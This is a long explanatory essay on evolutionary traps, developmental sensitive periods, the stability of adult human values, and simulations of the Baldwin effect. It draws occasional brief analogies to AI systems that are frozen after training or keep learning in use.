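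Experience may refine one innate response and leave another unchanged. Tinbergen describes Alfred Seitz's work on a cichlid, a tropical fish. A male raised alone would court a silvery ball, whereas normal males would not court even an accurate model of a female. But both the isolated male and the normal males would fight the same crude dummies.

Young animals start life with some preferences. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newly hatched chicks with no experience of faces prefer to approach face-like patterns. They also prefer points of light that move like a walking animal to the same points rotating rigidly. These early preferences are compatible with Lehrman's objection, which concerns how they arise and how much they later change.

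### How an evolutionary trap works

Outside the laboratory, people can create false cues by accident. In an evolutionary trap, such a cue still triggers the response that selection once favoured, but the outcome is now bad.

Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, in which the waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Some roads and buildings reflect such light more strongly than a stream does, and in this respect resemble Tinbergen and Perdeck's rod. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, consider this perhaps the most compelling kind of trap, because the insects lay their eggs on the artificial surface and the eggs die. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, mention caddis flies that mate and lay eggs on panes of glass.

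A preference for polluted surroundings is a trap only if the animal or its young do worse there. Hale and colleagues let females of an Australian midge choose between dishes of water from four wetlands. The females preferred water from the sites with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived just as well in it. Females partly avoided very salty water, but some still laid eggs in it, and fewer of their young hatched, survived and became adults.

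The lake sturgeon, a long-lived North American fish, may face a trap that depends on timing. It starts spawning mainly in response to warming water, a new moon and falling river levels. In the past, larvae from early spawning developed in cold water, which made them larger. They began drifting downstream after about 30 days, so they often drifted under the next new moon, when predators that hunt by sight have trouble finding them. Many other larvae and insects drifted with them, which gave the predators something else to eat.

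A warm spell after spawning can upset this schedule. In earlier research, larvae that developed at an average of 18.3°C were ready to drift 13.5 days sooner than larvae at 15.4°C. That difference is nearly half a lunar month, enough to shift their drift from a dark night to a moonlit one.

In *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They split the eggs of eight sturgeon families between water at 10°C and water at 18°C, which produced larvae averaging 21.9 mm and 19.1 mm long, respectively. They released larvae into an artificial stream with two rock bass, a common predator, and counted the survivors after an hour. Across 64 trials, they varied the larvae's size, the light and the number of other prey.

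Converted to percentages, their statistical model gives the following survival rates when other prey were plentiful:

| Larvae | Dark, as at new moon | Moonlit |
|---|---|---|
| Large, from cold water | 69% | 43% |
| Small, from warm water | 58% | 19% |

Moonlight was much more harmful to small larvae than to large ones. The number of other prey had the largest effect. When other prey were scarce, only about 17% of large larvae survived, even in the dark.

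Riedy and colleagues conclude that the sturgeon is vulnerable to an evolutionary trap. Their experiment shows that following the old cues can now greatly reduce survival, but not that spawning later would be better. Late-spawned larvae are usually small, drift with few other animals and are more likely to be exposed to moonlight. The same model estimates about 6% survival under those conditions, so early spawning could still be better even though its advantage has shrunk. The trials also took place in an artificial stream with only one kind of predator.

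### When learning helps an animal escape

Learning can free an animal from a trap only if the animal survives the mistake, gets another chance, and receives timely feedback that it can connect with what it did. The midges don't get repeated chances, since females usually mate once and die within two or three days of laying. A sturgeon may spawn in many different years, but its larvae drift away about a month after it spawns, and it has no obvious way to learn how many of them a rock bass ate.

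The red-necked grebe, a diving bird, seems much better placed to learn from a poor choice of pond. It lives for many years, sees within one season whether its chicks survive, and can choose a different pond the next year. In *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy...*, Kloskowski (2021) studied grebes on carp ponds in eastern Poland between 1996 and 2014. He recorded 93 decisions by 53 marked birds about where to breed the following year.

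The farmers stocked some ponds with carp fry about 3 mm long. These ponds offered adult grebes little food in spring, but the fry grew to a good size for chicks by early summer. The farmers stocked other ponds with year-old carp, some of them small enough for adult grebes to eat in spring. These ponds looked attractive when the birds were settling, but by the time the chicks hatched, the carp were too big for them to eat and had reduced the supply of insects and amphibians, and many broods died.

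The grebes did respond to this experience. In 33 of 40 cases, birds that had bred on a poor pond moved the next year, compared with 12 of 53 for birds from good ponds. Biologists call this rule "win-stay, lose-switch". The birds that moved also made informed choices. In 25 of the 33 moves, they chose a pond that had been good the year before, and many had visited their new pond during the previous breeding season.

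But the farmers often changed which fish they put in which pond. In 26 of the 33 moves, the birds ended up on a poor pond again. Good ponds were on average slightly more common than poor ones, so choosing at random would have put the birds on a good pond about half the time, but only 21% of their moves did. Of the 40 poor ponds the birds had bred on, 21 became good the next year, but residents returned to only three of those.

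The numbers are small, and some birds may have left the study area. Grebes from good ponds chose better the next year, but largely because the farmers happened to restock many of those ponds with fry. When seven good ponds turned poor, the resident grebes returned to all of them and raised no young there.

The grebes had learned accurate information about last year's ponds, but they wrongly treated a good pond as likely to stay good. That assumption is reasonable in natural wetlands, where food supplies change less from year to year. Kloskowski suggests that grebes would do better to associate the early presence of certain fish with hunger later on. This would extend an existing habit, since grebes already avoid ponds whose fish are too large for adults to eat. But they would have to turn down an immediate meal, and whenever a pond stayed the same from one year to the next, their old rule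 would work and experience would reinforce it.

This case is especially relevant to AI systems that learn in use, because updating a system's memory does not help if its way of deciding which memories still apply is out of date.

Flexible behaviour can also do harm when every animal adjusts at once. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, analyse a standard model in which two animals meet over a resource worth V. An aggressive animal, or "hawk", takes everything from a peaceful "dove", and two doves share. Two hawks fight, which costs them C between them. If C is larger than V, evolution settles on a proportion of hawks equal to V/C. In a population where a fraction h behave as hawks, the average payoff is

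V/2 − h²C/2.

With V at 1 and C at 2, half the population are hawks and the average payoff is 0.25. If the resource becomes more valuable and V rises to 1.5, animals that keep their old behaviour get an average payoff of 0.5. If they all adjust, 75% behave as hawks, and the payoff falls to about 0.19 because the extra fights use up more than the extra value. Flexibility is better if V instead falls to 0.5, when the flexible population again gets about 0.19 and the inflexible one gets nothing. Each animal's adjustment is sensible given what the others do, so better individual learning would not solve the problem.

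### A trap that arose inside the animals

An old preference can become harmful even if the environment stays the same. Mortier and Bonte found this by accident while trying to breed spider mites, tiny plant pests, with different plant preferences. In each generation, they put 100 females from each of 12 populations at a point where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf. After 24 hours, they kept only the mites that had chosen the desired plant, which was tomato for four populations, cucumber for another four, and alternated between the two for the rest. All the mites then bred on tomato.

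At the start, the mites reproduced about equally well on cucumber and tomato. After ten generations, they reproduced less well on cucumber than on tomato, but they still tended to choose cucumber. Their preference had become a trap because it had not changed along with their bodies.

Mortier and Bonte think that continued life on tomato maintained the mites' ability to use that plant, while random genetic change in small populations weakened their performance on cucumber. So adaptation would explain only part of the result. Mites that had grown up on tomato also chose it more often than those that had grown up on cucumber. This effect of experience could gradually weaken the trap, because a few mites would reach tomato by chance and leave more offspring, which would then be more likely to choose tomato.

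### How often fixed responses fail

A fixed response is most likely to fail when it depends on a few cues, those cues no longer predict the outcome that made the response useful, and nothing else the animal perceives can stop it. New conditions alone do not cause failure, as the midges in metal-polluted water show. The amount of harm depends on whether the animal can survive the error and whether learning or selection can correct it before conditions change again.

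These studies don't show how often instincts fail overall. Experimenters design false eggs and striped rods to fool animals, and conservation biologists look for traps where they already suspect a problem. Researchers rarely publish papers about cues that still work. Mortier and Bonte complain that researchers have often blamed an evolutionary trap without knowing what the animals preferred before conditions changed. Hale and colleagues observe that researchers have put more effort into documenting traps than into explaining the perception and decision-making behind them.

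Failures are easier to interpret when successes are counted too. Fabre's forty repetitions came from one wasp, and only Brockmann's sample of 31 showed how common such persistence was under her conditions. The Surrey wasps misdirected just 1.5% of their deliveries. A collection of striking failures by a frozen AI model would likewise need to be compared with the number of cases in which its old habits still worked.

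## Traits set early in life, and human values in adulthood

Some traits fall between fixed responses and lifelong learning because experience sets them early in life and they change little afterward. This is called developmental plasticity. The stage when experience shapes a trait most strongly is a sensitive period. If later experience has no effect at all, biologists often call the stage a critical period, which looks rather like training an AI model and then freezing it.

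### Imprinting and birdsong

Mayr's gosling learns whom to follow through filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it encounters in its first days. Most laboratory work uses domestic chicks, which will attach themselves to a rotating red box or a blue cylinder lit from inside. McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026) describes chicks that spent either 15 or 60 minutes with one of these objects. The next day, both groups preferred it about equally. Spending time with the other object before the test weakened the preference, but less so in chicks that had trained for 60 minutes. Two preferences can therefore look equally strong even when competing experience would weaken one more than the other.

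Imprinting can affect behaviour at least until the start of adulthood, but the bird's ability to learn may outlast the sensitive period. An imprinted chick avoids unfamiliar objects, so it gets little chance to become attached to them. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that researchers could reverse a chick's preference for a coloured ball by keeping the chick with a ball of another colour for long enough. In later experiments, though, the second attachment overrode the first without erasing it, and the preference for the first object tended to return with time, in one case after three days of isolation.

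Chemistry also helps to close the imprinting period. Chicks four to six days old normally can't be imprinted, but according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*, an injection of thyroid hormone makes them imprintable again after about half an hour. Extra hormone can't extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching, however.

Different species can learn closely related tasks on very different schedules. A zebra finch learns its song between about day 25 and day 90 and adds nothing new afterwards, according to *Correlated evolution between repertoire size and song plasticity*. Other songbirds keep acquiring songs throughout their lives. *Seasonal regulation of singing-driven gene expression associated with song plasticity* reports that a canary's song loses its structure by the autumn of its second year and becomes stable again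 in late winter, with some changes.

The length of the zebra finch's sensitive period also depends on what the bird hears. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, note that young zebra finches without an adult tutor stay able to learn for longer. So the period seems to end partly because the bird has obtained the information it needed, and not because of age alone.

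### Defences that water fleas grow

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia*, tiny freshwater crustaceans, change their bodies in response to predators. *Daphnia pulex* grows small spikes called neckteeth if its water contains a chemical released by phantom midge larvae that have been eating *Daphnia*. A few hours of exposure at the end of embryonic development are enough. *Ionotropic Glutamate Receptors Mediate Inducible Defense in the Water Flea Daphnia pulex* (Miyakawa, Sato and colleagues, 2015) reports that 73 of 89 juveniles grew neckteeth in water from fed midge larvae, compared with 3 of 39 in water from starved ones.

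The animal therefore builds its defence in response to a chemical, before it has met a predator. In *Ontogenetic Sequence of Differential Gene Expression in Predator‐Induced Daphnia pulex*, Rozenberg, Weiss and colleagues (2026) triggered the response with a single compound made in the laboratory. Because the animal responds to a chemical, pesticides can trigger *Daphnia* defences when no predator is present. Nagano and Doi (2020), in *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses*, class such false alarms as ecological traps.

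Neckteeth, however, do not last for life. *D. pulex* has them only in its early juvenile stages, when it is small enough for midge larvae to eat. The main predator of its relative *D. longicephala* is the backswimmer, which hunts by sight and picks larger prey. In *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015) exposed this species to backswimmer chemicals starting at different ages. It began to respond in its second juvenile stage and could still start growing a protective crest when first exposed in its fifth. The crest developed two moults after exposure began. Each species is sensitive to its predator's chemicals at the age that lets it have its defence ready when it needs it.

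Some of these defences are reversible. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, describe a freshwater snail that thickens its shell when predators are around. The snail can fully reverse the thickening only if the predators disappear early in its development. *Daphnia barbata* can dismantle defences it grew against one predator but not those it grew against another. So we can infer little from a trait's sensitive period about how long the trait will last, or whether the animal can later remove it.

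### Why sample first and then commit?

An animal that could adjust perfectly at any age would do better than one with a sensitive period, but real animals need time to build a body or a skill, and gathering information may delay the building. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan in which a young animal doesn't know whether its environment is safe or dangerous. At each step it can either observe a cue or develop one step further towards a body suited to one of the two environments. In the model, the best strategy is to observe early and then specialise.

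A simplified version shows why. Suppose the two environments are equally likely, development has ten steps, and each cue is right 75% of the time. The animal gains a point for every building step in the right direction and loses one for every step in the wrong direction. If it observes n cues, follows the majority and is right with probability p, its expected score is

(10 − n)(2p − 1).

The animal should observe three cues and then commit. With one cue, p is 0.75 and the score is 4.5. With three, p rises to about 0.84 and the score to 4.8. With five, p is almost 0.90, but only five steps remain for building, so the score falls to 4.0.

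Sensitivity also tends to fall even when observing has no downside, because each new cue changes the estimate less. If the first three cues agree, the estimated probability of danger rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. After ten agreeing cues, one contrary cue makes almost no difference. If its environment never changes, an animal can safely become very insensitive to new cues.

The same reasoning explains why noisy or inconsistent experience can prolong a sensitive period. Frankenhuis and Walasek point to rat pups raised in continuous white noise, whose hearing specialised later than normal. They also suggest that children who grow up in conditions like their parents' might lose plasticity sooner than those who grow up in quite different conditions, but they knew of no test of this in humans.

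### Changing environments keep the period open

Ten agreeing cues are much weaker evidence if the environment can switch. Suppose it has a 10% chance of switching between one step and the next, and cues are still right 75% of the time. However many cues agree, the estimated probability that the environment is in the state they indicate never rises above about 86% before the next cue. One contrary cue then lowers it to 67%, and a second lowers it to 37%, which makes the other state more likely. In the unchanging environment, it would take ten contrary cues just to bring the estimate back to 50%.

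In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) worked out what this implies for development. Their simulated animals live where either seeds or fruit are plentiful, and which food is plentiful can change at any time. At each of ten steps, an animal receives an unreliable cue about the current food, then either specialises slightly for one food or waits. It can switch to specialising for the other food, but it can't undo earlier specialisation. Adults can't specialise any further, and their reproductive success depends on how well their bodies suit the food available.

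To measure plasticity, the researchers simulated pairs of clones, separated them at different ages and gave them opposite cues from then on. A larger difference between the adults meant that cues after that age had mattered more. Wherever plasticity evolved, some remained at the final step. Sensitive periods still appeared, often near the end of development, because the latest cues were the best guide to the conditions the adult would soon face.

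A changing environment doesn't always favour openness. When one food was more common in the long run, and adulthood was long or the cues were poor, the best strategy was to ignore experience and specialise in the common food from the start. An adult that lives for twenty steps without being able to adjust will go through many changes, so the conditions of its youth are a bad guide to the rest of its life. Walasek and colleagues contrast this with a model in which adults can keep adjusting and a long life favours more plasticity. By this logic, developers of a system that must run unchanged for a very long time should fit it to the whole range of conditions it may meet, and give little weight to the conditions at the time they built it.

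The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, plasticity does not reduce an animal's fitness, and evolution has already adapted the animals to how often their environment changes and how reliable the cues are. An animal whose environment began to change faster than it did in the species' past would give old evidence too much weight, much as the Polish grebes did with last year's ponds.

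Animals in stable environments don't always have to live with their early mistakes either. In a 2025 model by Walasek and colleagues, the ability to dismantle traits built earlier often evolved even though the environment never changed during an animal's life. When the animals began with a fairly good idea of their environment, dismantling was most common with moderately reliable cues, which were good enough to act on but wrong often enough to need correcting.

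### Early conditions as a forecast

Some biologists think early experience prepares an animal for the conditions it will meet as an adult. Peter Gluckman and Mark Hanson called this a predictive adaptive response. The evidence for it is good in some short-lived animals. If a pregnant field cricket encounters a predatory spider, her young develop defensive behaviour that helps them survive where such spiders live. The young face the danger within days and in the same place, so the prediction is likely to be right.

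The best-known human evidence comes from the Dutch famine of 1944–45, which began and ended abruptly in a population that was otherwise fairly well fed. *Obesity in Young Men after Famine Exposure in Utero and Early Infancy* (Ravelli, Stein and Susser, 1976) used the records of 300,000 men examined for military service at 19. Men whose mothers had starved in the first half of pregnancy were more often obese than men the famine had not affected. Later work found that people exposed before birth also controlled their blood sugar less well at about age 50. According to the forecast hypothesis, their bodies had prepared for scarcity by storing energy, but they grew up with plenty of food.

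The siege of Leningrad offers a comparison because food stayed scarce there for longer. Stanner, Bulmer and colleagues (1997), in *Does malnutrition in utero determine diabetes and coronary heart disease in adulthood?*, found that people exposed to the siege before birth had no more trouble with blood sugar than people born just before it. That fits the idea that preparing for scarcity before birth does no harm if food stays scarce afterward. But the study had only 549 participants, and the siege killed so many people that the survivors may have been unusually robust.

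Early harm can explain the Dutch results without assuming that the fetus forecasts how much food it will have later. A starved fetus may develop a weaker pancreas, which makes it harder to cope with a rich diet in later life. The obesity figures also fit poorly with a simple forecast. Men exposed to hunger at the end of pregnancy or in early infancy were less often obese, even though hunger at that stage was as good a sign of future scarcity as hunger earlier in pregnancy.

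A better test is whether people who had a poor start do better than others when conditions are poor again. *Influence of early-life nutrition on mortality and reproductive success during a subsequent famine in a preindustrial population* (Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa, 2013) used Finnish parish records from the famine of the 1860s. People born in years of poor harvests did worse in the famine than people born in good years. This is consistent with early harm and is the opposite of what the forecast hypothesis predicts.

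Theory also gives a reason to doubt long-range forecasts. Frankenhuis and Walasek report that in models of long-lived animals, such forecasts evolve only if conditions are very strongly correlated over time and cues are very accurate. If the correlation between one year's food supply and the next is 0.95, and each year depends only on the year before, the correlation between food supplies 20 years apart is only 0.36.

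Early hardship might instead predict the future condition of the animal's own body. If hardship has done lasting damage and shortened the animal's life expectancy, reproducing sooner makes sense whatever the later environment is like. British women who had a life-shortening disease in childhood tended to have their first child younger, even when the illness was unrelated to signs of a stressful environment such as poverty. Wild macaques in Southeast Asia also grow faster after a poor start, though early food supply there predicts almost nothing about later supply. On this account, early harm is real and part of the response to it is adaptive.

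### Do adults' values change?

Humans learn throughout their lives, and they are the only species whose values researchers can study by asking. Psychologists usually ask people how important they find aims such as security, tradition, power, new experiences or other people's welfare, and repeat the questions years later.

They then look at two kinds of stability, that of people's rank order and that of the average. Rank-order stability is high if the people who cared most about security at the start still care most about it at the end. If three people rate security at 2, 3 and 4, and later at 4, 5 and 6, their order is the same but the average has risen. If the first and third people swap ratings instead, the average stays at 3 even though each of them has moved by two points. A single AI system has no rank order to preserve, so the relevant measure is how far its own values have moved.

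Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Participants' values changed little on average, and people largely kept their positions relative to one another.

Three years is a short time, and people's answers also vary for trivial reasons. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in answers to 183 General Social Survey questions on attitudes and behaviour. The survey interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if they vary around a settled view, both should predict it equally well. The results were mixed but fitted settled views better. Most of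 the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

Moving to a new society can shift people's values, at least for a while. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo surveyed a small group of Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Values that had changed soon after the move had tended to return towards their earlier levels two years later (*Rebound Effect in Personal Values*, 2013).

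### Early adulthood as a sensitive period

In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) modelled how sensitive periods can evolve to occur after infancy when the reliability of cues changes as an animal grows up. For instance, the attention a baby gets for being cute is a poor guide to how attractive it will be to partners as an adult, but the attention a teenager gets is a better one. Political attitudes might also have a late sensitive period, since young adults are often meeting institutions and people outside their family for the first time.

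Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College, in Vermont, is the classic case. In the 1930s, the college's students were women from mostly wealthy, conservative families, and many of their teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Newcomb found that most of these women were still fairly liberal in the early 1960s. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb (1991), in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span*, reported that their views remained very stable up to 1984.

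A study of one college can't show that young adults in general are more open to change. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) used three national surveys, each of which interviewed the same American voters repeatedly. Two of the surveys did so over four years. Krosnick and Alwin separated real changes in attitude from unreliable answers. Adults up to about 25 changed most, and susceptibility then dropped and stayed low. People over 65 gave less consistent answers, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to measurement error.

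Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, found that susceptibility to attitude change rises again among older people. The evidence that young adults are impressionable is therefore better than the evidence that attitudes resist change afterwards. These studies also concern political attitudes, which can change while the underlying values stay the same.

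### What holds human values in place

People can evidently learn for decades without their values changing beyond recognition, but learning is not the only influence on those values. They and the people around them keep bodies that get hungry, feel pain and need company. Someone who stops caring about others' welfare soon meets disapproval and perhaps legal punishment. People also choose surroundings that suit them. Newcomb thought the Bennington women stayed liberal partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who shared their views. An AI system that keeps learning may have none of these supports, or its users may all push it in the same direction.

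The studies are also far too short to show what would happen over centuries. Suppose the correlation between people's values now and ten years from now is 0.9. If each decade's changes build on the last, the correlation after 300 years would be 0.9^30, or about 0.04, and almost none of the original differences between people would remain. If the changes are only fluctuations around a settled view, the correlation could still be 0.9. Kiley and Vaisey's results, which cover four years, favour the second possibility, but even if only a small part of the change lasted, it would matter over 300 years.

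No human has had to keep the same values for centuries. Societies change partly because older people die and younger ones, who formed their views under different conditions, take their place. If a single AI system ran for centuries, any such change would have to happen within that system.

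## The Baldwin effect: simulations of learning and evolution together

An animal's experience does not rewrite the genes it passes on, so its offspring have to learn the same things again. But if animals survive because they can learn a useful behaviour, their distant descendants may be born with it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin. In *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, Papineau qualifies his definition of how the effect occurs with "if it ever does". Most of the evidence for it comes from computer simulations.

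### Learning first, instinct later

In 1896, Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn each proposed what is now called the Baldwin effect. According to Turney's *How to Shift Bias*, Baldwin wanted to explain how a complex instinct could evolve in small steps. An animal with only half of a nest-building routine could not build a nest, so it is hard to see why selection would favour that animal.

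Baldwin answered that an animal born with half the routine may learn the other half, survive, and pass on the half it was born with. Because learning takes time and effort, a descendant born with a little more of the routine has an advantage. If the environment stays the same for long enough, instinct may gradually replace learning.

The result looks like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed in. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains the difference with a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves. Lamarck thought that stretching would give the animal's young slightly longer necks. On Baldwin's account, the young inherit only their parent's ability to stretch. That ability keeps the population alive, and any animals that happen to be born with longer necks do even better.

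The British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed a similar process for the development of the body, and in the 1950s he tested it on fruit flies. He heated the pupae, which caused some to develop wings missing a cross-vein, and bred from those flies. In fewer than 20 generations, some flies lacked the vein even without being heated. Waddington called this genetic assimilation. The original flies already carried genes that made losing the vein more likely, and his breeding brought these together until heat was no longer necessary. So a response to the environment can stop depending on it fairly quickly. The flies had not learned anything, though, and the missing vein was an advantage only because Waddington bred from flies without it.

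### Twenty switches

Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of the Baldwin effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated animal has a brain with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. A gene comes in three versions, or alleles. Allele 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the animal can set for itself. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible combinations of connections is useful, and an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

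Each animal learns by setting all its switches at random. If it hits the good setting, it recognises this and stops. Otherwise it tries again, up to 1,000 times. An animal with even one wrong allele can never find the good setting.

Turney gives the numbers. The population had 1,000 animals, and at the start a quarter of the alleles were 1, a quarter were 0 and half were ?. The good setting had every connection present. An animal that found it after i guesses had a fitness of

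F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000,

so an animal born with the good setting scored 20 and one that never found it scored 1. Fitter animals had more offspring, which inherited a mixture of their parents' original alleles and nothing that the parents had learned.

A random animal has no wrong allele with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so about three animals in the first generation could succeed. Such an animal with ten ? alleles has 1,024 combinations to guess from and about a 62% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 guesses. But the animals without a wrong allele have about 13 ? alleles on average, and with 13 the chance is only about 11%. More often than not, the whole first generation fails, and no animal succeeds until mating produces a better combination of alleles.

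Evolution without learning has far worse odds, because an animal whose alleles are each 1 or 0 at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of having the good setting. Fifty generations of 1,000 animals make 50,000 attempts, so the chance that the good setting ever appears is below 5%. It never appeared in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning. When the animals could learn, the wrong alleles quickly disappeared. After 50 generations, about 55% of the alleles were 1 and 45% were ?, so an average animal had about 11 innate connections and 9 learned ones.

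The ? alleles persist because a few switches are easy to set. An animal with nine of them has an average fitness of about 11.6, so making some of those connections innate improves fitness a lot. With five switches, the animal needs 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4. With one, it needs two guesses on average and scores 19.96. Making that last connection innate raises fitness by only 0.2%, which chance can easily outweigh.

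Inman Harvey ran a version of the model for 500 generations in 1993. The ? alleles became rarer but never disappeared, because random mutation kept reintroducing them. Some of the learning in Mayr's open programs might have a similar explanation. An animal may learn a detail that never changes because learning it is so easy that selection only weakly favors making it innate.

### When the whole population becomes innate

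In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only the first half of Baldwin's idea, that selection favours the ability to learn. Wrong alleles vanished from their simulation, but ? alleles remained common. The second half, that instinct replaces learning, requires the ? alleles to vanish too. Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the model many thousands of times and followed each successful run until every animal had the good setting from birth.

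This happened in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the probability at about 9 in 100 million. Learning made an innate solution nearly two million times more likely, but most runs still failed to reach it. In those runs, a 0 or a ? became universal at one or more of the 20 connections. The original model has no mutation, so the population could never get the correct allele back. In one run, a ? became universal at a connection after only 91 generations, and from then on every animal had to learn that connection.

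Easier learning did not always make an innate solution more likely. The chance was highest when each animal had roughly 250 guesses, far fewer than the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed. With more guesses, animals that still had switches to set did almost as well as animals born with the good setting, so selection barely distinguished between them. But when Fontanari and Santos let the number of guesses evolve, selection favoured animals with many, which made the population less likely to evolve the innate solution.

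All these figures depend on the extreme assumption that 20 connections are worthless until all of them are right. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if evolution can reach a behaviour through useful intermediate stages. Fontanari and Santos think that real organs evolved this way. The good setting also never changes in the model, which favours an innate solution.

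### Learning can hide good and bad genes

Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar limit with a more realistic kind of learning. They evolved 200 neural networks to recognise pictures of the letters A to E. Genes set each network's weights at birth, and training then adjusted them. The networks that recognised the most letters after training had the most offspring, which inherited the weights their parents had at birth.

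Suppose network A recognises one letter at birth and network B recognises two. After brief training, A recognises four letters and B still recognises two. Selection after training then favours A, which started closer to a full solution although it did worse at first. If training goes on much longer, both networks recognise all five letters and have the same number of offspring, so selection no longer favours the one with better genes. In the simulation, the genes improved fastest with a moderate amount of training. They improved more slowly with 500 training examples per network than with no training at all.

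Keesing and Stork also compared giving every network 20 training examples with giving each one a random number between 0 and 40. The genes improved faster when the number varied. Some networks then got very little training, so they did well only if their inherited weights were already good.

Turney complains that computer scientists had focused on the benefits of learning and neglected its drawbacks. He lists ten trade-offs between rigid and plastic traits. Instinct is more reliable, because a learner may never have the experience it needs. An animal that has to learn to defend itself is also in danger until it has learned. But he describes instinct as brittle and says learning copes better with variation.

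Turney also compares instinct to a strong bias in a machine-learning system, meaning a strong preference for some conclusions before the system has seen any data. A strong bias is better when it is correct, because the system needs less data and random errors mislead it less, but a weak bias is better when it is wrong, because it takes less evidence to correct. He concludes that a system should usually begin with a weak bias and strengthen it gradually. Young animals that sample their environment before committing themselves do much the same.

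### Bodies that make learning easier

Evolution can also make a behaviour easier to learn without making it innate. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) simulated this with virtual creatures that had a spherical head and up to ten jointed limbs. Each run began with 576 different bodies. Each body's neural network controller learned by trial and error, over 5 million steps, to cross flat ground, cross hills and rubble, or push a box across rough ground to a target.

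The program repeatedly picked four creatures at random and copied the body of the one that performed best after learning. It made one small change to the copy, such as adding a limb or altering a joint. The new creature started with a random control network, so it inherited nothing its parent had learned about moving.

Selection depended only on how well a creature performed at the end of learning, not on how fast it learned, but later generations also learned faster. Among the 100 best creatures, the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved within ten generations. In one line of descent, an eighth-generation creature matched its first-generation ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time. Gupta and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the creatures' bodies, which became more stable and used less energy. A body that doesn't fall over easily is easier to control,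 which helps at the start of learning as well as at the end.

Gupta and colleagues call this a stronger form of the Baldwin effect because it doesn't need selection for fast learning. But it is weaker in another respect, since evolution built only part of the solution into the body and every creature still had to learn to walk.

On seven of eight new tasks, all learned from scratch, bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground also did better than bodies that had evolved on flat ground. So a population can adapt to its own environment and get better at learning other tasks at the same time.

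### What happens to goals after behaviour becomes innate

Learning relies on an inherited sense of what counts as success. Hinton and Nowlan's animals recognise the good setting when they find it, but the model doesn't cover how they acquired this ability. Real animals can't work out how each action will affect their number of descendants. Turney points out that they therefore pursue simpler goals, such as finding sweet and fatty food.

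In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which goals evolve together with behaviour. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes its design. Agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two neural networks. An action network decides which way to move, and an evaluation network rates the agent's current situation. Genes set the weights of both networks at birth. Learning then changes the action network, but the evaluation network stays the same for life, so it acts as the agent's inherited goals.

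At every step, the agent compares its rating of the current situation with its rating of the previous one. Learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations if the rating has risen, and less likely if it has fallen. For example, if an agent's evaluation network gives high ratings to being near food, its rating rises when it happens to step towards a plant, and it gradually learns to approach plants. An agent whose network gives low ratings to being near food would learn just as efficiently to avoid plants, and would starve.

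In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents weren't scored; an agent could reproduce if it ate enough and escaped the predators. Its offspring inherited its original genes with some mutations. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out, followed closely by those that only learned. Populations that only evolved died out far sooner.

Mutation alters all genes, so if a gene stays nearly the same throughout a population, selection is probably removing the altered versions. In the early generations of the runs, the genes for rating food highly stayed fairly constant, while the genes for the initial behaviour towards food varied. Agents still had to learn to approach food, and those that didn't rate it highly could not learn to do so. Later, the genes for approaching food became constant, and the genes for rating it highly began to vary. Agents now approached food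 from birth, so they had much less need for the goal that their ancestors had used to learn this behaviour.

Ackley and Littman called a related effect shielding. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) defines it as a well-adapted innate action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. An agent may thus inherit a harmful goal and still behave well, because its good behaviour comes from the innate action network rather than from that goal.

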